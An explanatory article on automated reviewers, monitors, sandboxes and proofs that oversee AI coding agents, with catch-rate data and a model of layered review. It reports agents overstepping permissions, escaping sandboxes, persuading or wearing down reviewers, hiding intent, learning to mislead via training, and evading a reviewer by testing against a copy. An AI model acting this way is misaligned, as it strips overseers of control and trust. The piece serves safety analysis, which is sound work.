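Many permission prompts now go to an automated reviewer, a classifier or second AI model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's version, auto mode, became the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. In October, the company announced that it would also become the default in most Claude apps on its main subscription plans. OpenAI added a similar feature, Auto-review, to Codex in April. The two work differently, but both leave people with far fewer actions to approve.

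### How auto mode handles an action

Suppose the developer with the broken checkout page runs the agent in auto mode. Permission rules apply first. The agent can read and search files because this changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the project, since the developer can inspect and undo those edits through the version history. Any rule the developer has written to allow the project's tests still applies, but auto mode disables broader rules, such as one allowing every Python command.

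Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, go to a classifier. Anthropic built it with two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the second stage reviews the same information, reasons before answering, and makes the final decision. In the example, the classifier should let the agent install a package that the project already lists, but it might block one that the agent found elsewhere.

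The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. The agent in the Fedora case wore down a maintainer with plausible replies, and this design gives an agent less opportunity to influence the classifier this way. The drawback is that the classifier lacks context, so if an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the name or made it up.

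When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route rather than work around the block. Often it finds one, and the user doesn't have to step in. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If no user is available, the run ends instead.

A separate filter checks web pages, files and other material for prompt injection, or hidden instructions meant to make an agent act against its user's wishes. If the filter finds something suspicious, it adds a warning before the agent reads the material.

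Anthropic gives examples from its own staff's use of auto mode. When an employee asked for read-only access to billing information, the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the account, and auto mode caught the mismatch. In another case, auto mode stopped an agent from shutting down processes across roughly two thousand machine environments, which would have interrupted other people's training runs. A hurried user could easily have approved either action, but these examples don't show how often the classifier misses such actions.

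### How Auto-review handles a request

In Codex's sandbox, the agent can read files, edit those in designated folders and run local commands without asking. It must request permission to do anything outside the sandbox, such as contact a website. The user reviews these requests in manual mode, but Auto-review sends them to a second agent, which considers what the user asked for, the environment, the security policy and the likely effects of the action.

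The second agent has only this job. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent trying to finish a task is under pressure to treat the sandbox boundary as one more obstacle. If the second agent refuses a request, the first gets an explanation and can look for a safer way to continue. Repeated refusals stop the run.

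OpenAI illustrates the process with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. In manual mode, the other 720 would each have interrupted the user. The reviewing agent approved 713 of them and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. The proportions vary with the work and the sandbox settings.

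### What is left for people

The user now has three decisions to make instead of 720, each about something a reviewer has already refused. This should make it easier to pay attention, since people in experiments did worse when they had many prompts to answer and when dangerous items were rare. But Trębacz and colleagues don't report how well users handled the remaining decisions.

The user also cannot correct a mistake they never see. If all seven denials were justified and the reviewer caught 90% of dangerous requests, the 713 requests it approved would include about one more dangerous one. Someone would have to read hundreds of approvals to find it, which is the work Auto-review is meant to remove.

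Nobody individually approves the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox either. Many of these will be ordinary code edits, and an agent could plant a security flaw in one without asking to leave the sandbox. Auto mode has the same gap because it allows edits inside the project without running the classifier on them. In both products, catching such a flaw depends on later tests and code review.

Automated reviewers remove permission prompts but can add to the burden of code review. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three finished pull requests the next morning. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans produce about 25% more pull requests. People who choose auto mode may have been more productive anyway, but some of the difference probably comes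 from agents working longer without interruption. The company that He and colleagues studied already had more pull requests than its reviewers could properly examine.

The engineers in Vorwerck's article still check some actions themselves. When Zhou has Claude Code review a colleague's pull request, he reads the review before it goes out. Chad Kunsman of the software company Gusto approves every action by hand when an agent is working on live infrastructure. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. All three keep control of actions that affect others or could be hard to undo. Anthropic published these accounts to promote auto mode, so they don't show how common such habits are among auto mode's users.

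Before auto mode existed, Zhou had started building a reviewer that approved about 90% of actions as routine and sent anything sensitive to a person. That person would have handled around 1,000 of every 10,000 actions, compared with only three in OpenAI's example. Designers partly decide how much human review remains in a system with an automated reviewer, and their decision affects what kind of mistake is likely. People may stop reading carefully if they have 1,000 decisions to make, but if they see only three, they depend almost entirely on the automated reviewer to recognise danger.

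### Catch rates in tests

Both companies tested their reviewers on actions that should have been blocked. Some tests used overeager actions, in which an agent trying to help goes further than its user wanted.

| Automated reviewer | What the test contained | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, first published results | 52 real overeager actions | 83% |
| Auto mode, first published results | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 94.3% |
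| Auto mode, after changes | Apollo Research's synthetic attacks in real coding sessions | 93% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections | 99.3% |

Auto mode's 83% catch rate is the only result in the table from real actions, and Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number". That rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%. The set also leaves out actions that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest to catch.

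In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised it. Users know better than any classifier what they meant, so a user who reads the prompt has an advantage here. This may be one reason Anthropic says switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who already check every action carefully.

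Developers can also choose how cautious to make a reviewer. When tested alone, the first stage of Anthropic's auto mode missed 6.6% of real overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Anthropic added a second stage, which cut these false alarms to 0.4% but raised the share of missed overeager actions to 17%. A company using agents on a hospital's live systems might prefer more interruptions and fewer misses.

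Auto-review's test of overeager actions covered unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. OpenAI created the cases because its own traffic contained too few dangerous ones. In the prompt injection test, Auto-review caught 99.3% of attempts to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. The rate falls to 90.2% when OpenAI includes destructive deletions and data tampering. OpenAI says the additional misses were mostly actions that weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed with the reviewer. That may be right, but the result then depends heavily on someone's view of what counts as serious.

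OpenAI also checked whether Auto-review would get in the way of ordinary work. It approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. This is good evidence that the product is convenient, but users approve nearly everything, so agreeing with them is little evidence of safety.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks testing auto mode by inserting attacks into records of real coding sessions. The attacks covered a broad range of failures, data theft and safety-related threats. Apollo first showed Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then tested the new version on a second set that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks that the old version would have missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old version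 would have caught.

Across both sets, misses fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% is probably somewhat too low, because it includes attacks that Anthropic had used to improve the classifier, but the gains on the unseen set show that the changes also helped against new attacks. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, where Claude would not normally do anything so malicious. But ordinary use may be no easier for the classifier, because an overeager action can look like a sensible way to finish the task. The earlier version missed more of such actions than of the synthetic data thefts.

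### What the prompt-injection trials measured

Anthropic also commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection. The company tried 72 scenarios ten times each, for 720 attempts per model and setting. A successful attack would have caused serious harm in real use, such as financial fraud or theft of sensitive data. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 42 of 720 (5.83%) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

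The trial is very weak evidence that auto mode is a much better reviewer, because only 0.09% of attacks, or about one in 1,100, succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks off. The Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks themselves, which left auto mode with almost nothing to stop. The trial is therefore strong evidence about the models' own resistance to attacks.

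With Codex's restrictions off, 137 of the 720 attacks (19.03%) succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review mode had about 69% fewer successful attacks. The reviewing agent may not account for all of this large improvement, because the two settings also differ in whether Codex has a sandbox.

The zero for auto mode is also less precise than it sounds. Ten attempts at the same scenario are not independent tests, and with only 72 scenarios, this result alone cannot easily rule out a true success rate of a few per cent for new kinds of attack. Trajectory Labs used its own connection to the web browser, so the trial left out protections that OpenAI and Anthropic build into their browser extensions. OpenAI had also released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

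AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) found that the same AI monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the researchers generated them. The small differences between companies' published catch rates are therefore a poor basis for choosing between their products.

The evidence still favours automated reviewers over people routinely clicking to approve actions. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, the classifier far outperformed people, and its catch rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. Even the worst miss rate in AISI's study would be much better than the testers' performance, though the tests aren't directly comparable. None of these trials compared an automated reviewer with an expert who had time to investigate one important action.

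### Limits that the developers acknowledge

OpenAI says users should not treat Auto-review as a guarantee of security. The company's testers found commands that Auto-review wrongly approved. OpenAI is fixing these cases but doesn't expect a system of this kind ever to provide firm guarantees. A better model can wrongly approve fewer commands, but the decision will still depend on a model's judgement.

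OpenAI also says Auto-review is not designed to protect against a model that strategically hides its intent. Such a model could make a request that looks harmless or act inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check individual actions. OpenAI recommends other kinds of monitoring for this risk, including monitoring the model's reasoning. A person answering permission prompts would also struggle to catch such a model, because they would see the same harmless-looking request and not what happened inside the sandbox.

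Auto mode has a related weakness. Anthropic tuned its classifier mainly to catch overeager actions and honest mistakes, because it had examples of those from internal use. In its later account of the summer's incidents, Anthropic identified two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A classifier can block a harmful action whatever the model's reasons for it, but results on 52 cases of overeager coding are weak evidence of how well it would stop a model that persists in an attack.

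Anthropic sensibly advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but users must then recognise in advance which work is high-stakes. An agent that misunderstands its surroundings may change a live database during what everyone thought was a test. Permissions that block test agents from live data would be more dependable than expecting the user to switch to manual review in time.

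### Monitoring inside AI companies

Automated reviewers like these act before an action runs. AI companies also use models to read records of their agents' actions and flag signs of trouble, sometimes after the event. Apollo's staff describe AI monitors as the main oversight of agents that developers use internally. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) adds that the monitors are often built from a developer's own internal models. A monitor and an agent from the same family of models could share weaknesses.

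This makes outside checks of the monitoring important. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low. It describes monitoring of past activity and barriers that can block harm, including sandboxes, classifiers and reviews of pull requests. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the conclusion was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

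After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, METR's reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. If risk is low mainly because models can't yet do enough damage, the present safety record is poor evidence that the same monitoring would be adequate for more capable models.

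Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and did not test the monitors. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. The review supports doubts about the monitoring but does not give a catch rate.

Coverage is another problem. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is, describes Anthropic's monitoring as partial and reports that about 50 agent runs a week go to manual review. Reviewers may well examine those 50 closely, but they can't catch a bad run that the automated monitor misses.

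METR also estimated that OpenAI's monitors could cover only about 75% to 94% of the company's internal agent activity on GPT-5.5 or stronger models, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). If bad actions were spread evenly, even a monitor that caught 90% of the bad actions it examined would catch only about 68% of all bad actions with 75% coverage, or 85% with 94% coverage. But bad actions might be concentrated in unmonitored activity, since an unusual experiment could easily be both riskier than ordinary work and less likely to have monitoring set up.

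AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that using one advanced AI agent to monitor another is already typical. AISI's tests of models before release indicate that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. Replacing human reviewers with AI monitors therefore doesn't permanently solve the problem of checking increasingly capable agents.

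### Sandboxes and permissions

A sandbox or a read-only account limits what an agent can do without having to detect which actions are dangerous. An agent with no network connection can't send a password to an outside address, however reasonable the request looks. These barriers work the same way on the thousandth action as on the first, whether the agent is mistaken or deceptive.

Some rules that sound equally firm still involve judgement. Auto mode has "hard denies", categories of action that its classifier is designed never to approve, such as sending secrets to an outside service. Users who want to take such an action have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. But the classifier must first recognise that an action belongs to one of these categories. Removing the network connection or the secret avoids that uncertainty.

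Companies can combine the two approaches. Nuro's engineers use settings to block some of the most dangerous commands outright, including those that delete a folder and everything in it. Gusto routes its agents' connections to many outside tools through a controlled gateway and gives the agents narrow permissions. Auto mode's classifier then checks the actions that remain possible. If the classifier makes a mistake, the agent's permissions still limit the damage it can do.

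The main drawback of a sandbox is inconvenience. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but demanding to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability, and access to the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. OpenAI found that restrictions frustrated users, some of whom switched them off. A sizeable minority of its internal users had allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file always allowed a command that started Codex with its usual protections disabled. Someone's earlier decision had made the barrier nearly useless, even though it needed no judgement when the agent acted.

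A barrier can also be missing without anyone realising. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes all four of its known break-ins to test environments that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic also discovered an eleven-month gap in classifier protection against some chemical and biological risks.

A tired reviewer may still stop some dangerous actions, whereas a missing network block stops none, and the same configuration error can affect every run in an environment. But a setting is much easier to test than a person's attention. Before each evaluation, a simple program could try to contact an outside address and cancel the run if it succeeded. This check would probably have exposed the open connections before Anthropic's agents used them.

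Even a correctly configured sandbox may fail if an agent can find a flaw in it. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, describe how an earlier version of that model escaped a constrained environment and then posted about its success on public websites. OpenAI's agents had also escaped, through the service that supplied their software packages. A sandbox that supports useful work is usually harder to secure than a completely sealed one, because a capable agent can attack each connection the work requires.

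Verma and Tkeshelashvili argue that tests before release can't be the main form of control, and recommend gradual deployment with live monitoring and procedures for handling incidents. They point out that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review before using it widely inside the company, but the most worrying behaviour emerged only in later, monitored use. A sandbox limits the damage from such behaviour, which gives people time to discover it. It works best when somebody also checks whether the agent is trying to escape.

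### Machine-checked proofs instead of reading code

Sandboxes limit what code can do when it runs, while formal verification can show that certain failures are impossible in the code itself. Someone states a property precisely, such as "this program never reads memory it shouldn't", and a person or AI model writes a mathematical proof that the program has it. A separate program, the proof checker, then checks every step. If the checker and its assumptions are sound, a faulty proof will fail, even if its author was careless or dishonest.

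A valid proof can replace part of code review because it covers every case within its stated limits, including those a reviewer would not think to try.

Until recently, proofs took too much work for most software. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. CompCert, a verified program that translates code into machine instructions, took about three person-years. Few open-source maintainers could spend that long proving that a volunteer's change was safe.

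AI has greatly reduced this obstacle. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude, working with the verification company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) puts the total length at about 900 times that of the seL4 proof. Nobody could review that much text line by line, but the proof checker makes that unnecessary.

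The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding programs large numbers of unusual inputs. Such testing can find a crash but can't show that no other input would cause one. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the new proofs cover the entry points of 239 test programs for all inputs under 64 megabytes, on a model of a Linux computer with a RISC-V processor. Within those limits, the programs finish without crashing, misusing memory or failing a built-in check.

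These guarantees don't cover every way of using the libraries, or whether a program does what its users want. Malicious code can steal a password without crashing, so a proof that the program wouldn't crash would not have exposed the kind of hidden malware that Demir found in the myNetwork pull request. A proof that the program contacted only approved addresses might have been more useful, but myNetwork is designed to scan networks, so someone would first have had to work out which connections were legitimate.

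People still have to choose the property and check that its formal statement means what they intended. They can use much the same statement of a common requirement, like memory safety, for many programs, which saves a lot of reading, but stating an unusual business rule correctly may be as difficult as reviewing the code. The billing program in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues ignored refunds, and a proof would have caught this only if somebody had included refunds in the definition of a correct balance.

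## Theory: how more capable agents change what review can catch

A proof checker, a sandbox, an automated reviewer and a person may all stand between an agent and the same harm. How much each one contributes depends on what the others miss, as a short formula shows:

dangerous actions that get through = dangerous attempts × first barrier's miss rate × second barrier's miss rate × …

A barrier's miss rate is the share of dangerous attempts it fails to stop, so a catch rate of 90% means a miss rate of 10%. Multiplying the miss rate by the average damage from a missed attempt gives the expected harm per dangerous attempt.

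Suppose a company's agents make 1,000 dangerous attempts a year. A sandbox misses 10% of them, an automated reviewer misses 10% and a person misses 50%. If the three fail independently, 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 attempts get through. Without the person, 10 would get through, and without the automated reviewer, 50 would. The person is the weakest of the three barriers but still halves the number of attempts that get through. If the company removed both technical barriers, the person would be the main safeguard by default, and 500 attempts would get through.

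### Barriers that fail together

Barriers rarely fail independently, because some attempts are harder for every reviewer to spot. Suppose half of all dangerous attempts are obvious and half are subtle, and that each of two reviewers catches 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each reviewer misses half of all attempts, so if their misses were independent, 25% would get past both. If their misses are independent only within each type, 1% of the obvious attempts and 81% of the subtle ones get past both, which is 41% of all attempts.

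AI models can perform unevenly even on tasks that take humans a similar amount of time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours. It failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If an AI reviewer's misses follow a similar pattern, running it ten times on the same change will not expose a kind of flaw it never recognises.

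Barriers can also share a blind spot because they rely on the same information. If a person and a classifier are both shown only the command that starts a script, both have little information about what the script contains. An agent could even create a shared blind spot deliberately. If it could try its code on a copy of the automated reviewer and submit only what passed, that reviewer would stop almost nothing, even if it had a high catch rate in tests.

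The formula still works if each miss rate covers only the attempts that got past the earlier barriers. Developers seldom publish these rates. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers is an exception, and the testers caught an even smaller share of the commands that the classifier had missed.

### Persistence

A reviewer who catches 90% of dangerous attempts is less likely to stop all of them as the number of attempts grows. If the attempts are independent, the chance of stopping three in a row is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.73, and the chance of stopping ten in a row is 0.35.

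| Catch rate per attempt | Stops all of 3 | Stops all of 10 | Stops all of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 0.1% | almost never |
| 90% | 73% | 35% | almost never |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 37% |

Real attempts affect one another. A reviewer who has caught one attempt will probably look harder at the next. The agent may also learn from each refusal what to hide, as the agent in July 2026 seems to have done when it kept revising its malicious code.

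What happens after a reviewer catches a harmful attempt can matter more than the catch rate. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of attempts. If the first caught attempt ends the agent's access, the chance of harm is 10%, because the agent must succeed on its first attempt. If the agent can try ten times, the chance of at least one success is 65%. A company can end its own agent's run, but an open-source maintainer can only block an account, and the agent may be able to open another.

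### More output than people can read

Greater capability affects review in at least five ways, and the easiest to quantify is the volume of output. Suppose ten developers each spend five hours a week on code review, close to the 10–15% of working time that Monperrus cites for large organisations. If their agents open 100 pull requests a week and each takes half an hour to read properly, reading them takes all 50 hours the team has for review.

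If output grows tenfold, the team needs 500 hours to read every pull request properly. In the time it has, it can read a tenth of them properly or spend three minutes on each. If 2% of pull requests are dangerous and a proper reading catches half of those, one dangerous change got through each week before the increase. If the team now reads a random tenth, it catches one of 20 dangerous changes and misses 19, so harm grows nineteenfold while output grows tenfold.

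Developers can catch more dangerous changes by choosing which changes to read. If they can pick out a tenth of the changes that contains 80% of the dangerous ones, they catch 8 and 12 get through. That is less harm than if they read at random, but still 12 times the original amount, and this approach relies on dangerous changes looking dangerous.

No company in the evidence has seen a clean tenfold rise, but at the company that He and colleagues followed, pull requests grew much faster than the number of reviewers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers using coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once, and contributing code faster. A researcher running three agents can watch only one closely. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published in November, put the median researcher's use of AI at $2,400 a day at list prices. Spending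 doesn't show how much of the output needed checking, but one person could hardly read everything that much computing produces.

### Actions that finish before anyone looks

AISI's latest results give some idea of how quickly a capable agent can do serious damage. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network that models try to break into. OpenAI's two Astra models took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. In April, the notable result was still a model's first success against a small, weakly defended network.

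*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to complete the test. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took a median of 15.4 hours, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. If a supervisor checked an agent's record once every 24 hours, at least one check would always fall during a 42.6-hour attack. An attack that began at a random time would have a 36% chance of starting and finishing between checks if it took 15.4 hours, and a 78% chance if it took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

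These times come from conditions that favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Defenders who noticed the intrusion could have slowed or stopped it. But an attacker can do harm long before it controls a whole network, and many damaging actions, such as deleting a database, take seconds.

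Speed therefore favours barriers that act before or during an action. People can still serve as one of these barriers if the system makes the agent wait. A company could let agents work at full speed on anything reversible and hold every payment or permanent deletion until someone approves it. This works only while such actions are rare enough for a person to consider each one.

### Flaws that are harder to see

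The designers of earlier AISI ranges planted a weak path for models to find, but Zero Energy had no such path. AISI spent five months building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. Constantin reports that AISI had not seen this in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

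The test measured how well the agent could break into a network, not how well it could hide flaws in code. But an agent that can find weaknesses specialists overlooked in their own network probably knows enough to leave a similar weakness in a pull request. In experiments, human reviewers often missed even ordinary mistakes that nobody had tried to hide.

Subtlety is especially damaging because it can weaken every barrier at once. In the company with three barriers, suppose more capable agents raise the miss rates of the sandbox and the automated reviewer from 10% to 20%, and the person's from 50% to 75%. No single change looks catastrophic, but together they raise the number of dangerous actions that get through from 5 to 30.

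The range results also suggest that technical controls may not hold while human review declines. Zero Energy used many recommended defences, and the models got through them. If agents improve faster at escaping sandboxes than at fooling people, human review could matter more than before, even if it catches a smaller share of problems.

### Arguments that reviewers find hard to resist

An agent can also raise a reviewer's miss rate by talking to the reviewer. The Fedora case shows that an agent can wear a reviewer down, but it doesn't show that more capable agents are more persuasive.

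There is experimental evidence that training can make a model's errors harder for reviewers to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval, a standard way of making them more helpful, and asked people to judge the answers in limited time. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. On programming problems, people accepted incorrect programs about 18 percentage points more often. Although nobody had trained the models to deceive, they had learned to produce work that passed a hurried inspection. This is worrying for anyone who relies on such inspections as a safeguard.

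Those models are now old, and developers have since changed their training methods. Still, the pressure to look right remains as models become more capable, and better models have more ways to respond to it. Reviewers can protect themselves by relying on evidence that doesn't depend on how persuasively the agent writes. Demir's sandbox, for example, gave the same result however plausible the replies from "Lena Brandt" were.

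### Long tasks made of harmless steps

Permission prompts are poorly suited to catching harm that comes from a combination of actions, since each prompt shows a single step. Suppose an agent reads a settings file that contains a password. Later it compresses the project folder to save space, and an hour after that it uploads the compressed folder to a site that displays test results. A user might reasonably approve each action, but together they publish the password.

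As a task gets longer, the number of pairs of actions that could be harmful in combination grows faster than the record a reviewer has to read. A run of 20 actions contains 190 pairs, while a run of 500 contains 124,750. No reviewer checks every pair. People understand a long run by asking what each part is for, which becomes hard when they have forgotten the earlier parts or never understood the plan.

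The tasks that agents can complete are getting longer. METR measures this with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that a model is predicted to complete half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

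A 27-hour horizon refers to how long a task would take a person, not how long an agent works alone. METR explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. This is arguably worse for a supervisor, because more than three days of skilled work may arrive in one afternoon. The horizon is also based on people with little background in the project, such as new employees. Someone who knows the code well might need much less time to do the work or check it.

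*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could still make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the growth rate is better established than the 27-hour estimate.

A larger doubt is whether benchmark horizons apply to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares them with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Naam extrapolates from benchmark scores to a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best models in September. That is 133 times the figure from OpenAI's internal work, which would therefore be about 12 minutes. Naam also discusses the objection that if a quarter of the jobs employees hand over are impossible or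 badly explained, no agent can reach 80% success overall, however capable it is.

The gap looks smaller at 50% success. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. This suggests a practical horizon of two or three hours, perhaps a tenth of METR's highest figure. OpenAI's agents evidently still fail or need help often enough that people stay involved in the longer tasks.

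Naam's criticism is a good reason not to assume that agents already do days of useful work without supervision. It is less reassuring about harm, because an unreliable agent can still be dangerous. An agent that fails four times out of five may be useless to an employer but useful to an attacker who can try five times at $168 each, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs.

### Ways in which capability could make review easier

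More capable agents might attempt fewer dangerous actions. They should misread fewer instructions and delete fewer databases by accident. It is uncertain whether they also become less willing to do harm deliberately, since some tests of newer models since July suggest they do and others suggest the opposite. Even if agents behave better, the total number of dangerous attempts falls only if the rate per task drops faster than the number of tasks grows. If agents do ten times as many tasks and attempt dangerous actions a tenth as often per task, reviewers face the same number of attempts, spread among ten times as much harmless work.

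Better explanations could also help if reviewers can check them, but a polished explanation isn't necessarily checkable. An agent that writes only "this change is safe" gives the reviewer nothing to test. If it instead points to the three lines that handle passwords and supplies a test that would fail if they were wrong, it may save the reviewer an hour.

The most promising way to help human reviewers is to have agents do some of the reviewing. Monperrus notes that a person usually reads only the changed lines, while an agent can also read the complete files, the tests and the history of every function involved. The agent can reproduce a suspected fault and propose a fix before a person has opened the pull request. Agents already do some supervisory work well. OpenAI puts their success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs, compared with 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

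### Whether AI help leaves an independent check

Suppose an AI reviewer catches 90 of 100 dangerous changes, and a person working alone would catch 50. If their misses were independent, the person would catch five of the ten that the AI reviewer missed, for a total of 95. Now suppose the person properly reads only one in five of the changes that the AI reviewer marked "no problems found". The person would then read two of the ten missed changes and catch one, for a total of 91.

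Suppose a company's employee catches 50 changes without AI, an AI reviewer alone catches 90, and the two together catch 91. The company could easily mistake the rise from 50 to 91 for success, even though the pair catches only one more change than the AI alone. To learn whether the person is still an independent check, the company has to count how many of the AI reviewer's misses the person catches, which combined accuracy doesn't show.

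Automation bias is a reason to expect that a software team would catch few of the problems an AI reviewer misses. But the flying experiment didn't involve code or a current AI reviewer, so the actual number is unknown.

It probably matters that Demir was suspicious before he asked Claude for a second opinion, because Claude was then checking his judgement instead of replacing it. A team could copy this by having reviewers record their own view before they see the AI reviewer's findings. That takes extra time, so it is realistic for a few important changes but not for hundreds of routine ones.

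A person is also more independent when they know something the AI reviewer does not, such as which actions they meant to authorise.

### The dispute over ending code review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus proposes that agents replace people as the mandatory reviewers of most changes. He argues that having agents write code and people review it is a dead end because people can't find the subtle errors in hundreds of lines of plausible code, and even if they could, there would soon be too much code to review. Instead, a separate agent would review each change and sign it off with test results, security scans and a record of its reasoning. A person would step in when the agent reports uncertainty or the change crosses a set risk threshold.

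The volume argument is strong because even excellent reviewers run out of time. The claim that agents already review well enough has weaker support. Monperrus presents no new experiment and relies partly on benchmarks in which agents fix known problems in existing projects and run tests to confirm the fix. Success on these benchmarks shows skill, but it doesn't show how often an agent would notice a flaw that another agent had deliberately hidden.

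Monperrus accepts that a model reviewing work may overlook the same weaknesses it tends to produce as an author, and that it may silently approve something where an unsure person would speak up. He recommends requiring several different reviewing agents, including specialised security models, to agree, and training agents to admit when they don't know. Using different models should help, though the example of obvious and subtle attempts shows that it helps least with flaws that are hard for all of them to catch.

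He also concedes that nobody has fully solved prompt injection, a weakness he says human reviewers don't have. He is right that hidden instructions don't work on people, but people can be manipulated in other ways, as the Fedora maintainer found.

Others would keep people in charge of what software is for, how it should be designed and whether to take serious risks. OpenAI, which has a commercial reason to promote automation, writes that its people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. METR's newest tests offer some support for keeping people in these roles. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring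 philosophical arguments. Training has improved models most on tasks where a computer can check the answer, which doesn't include judging whether a feature is what customers wanted.

This evidence may become outdated, since models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. The two sides agree on more than the paper's title suggests. Monperrus would reserve human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must take legal responsibility. He expects developers to become "specifiers", who state requirements precisely and judge results at a higher level. He doubts that pull requests are the right place to settle questions of design or ethics, and would settle them earlier, in design documents and requirements.

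Whether a person should read changes that look routine is still disputed. For honest mistakes, Monperrus has the better argument, because reading these changes usually finds little and reviewers' time would do more good elsewhere. His risk threshold works less well against deliberate sabotage, because an attacker can make a harmful change look routine.

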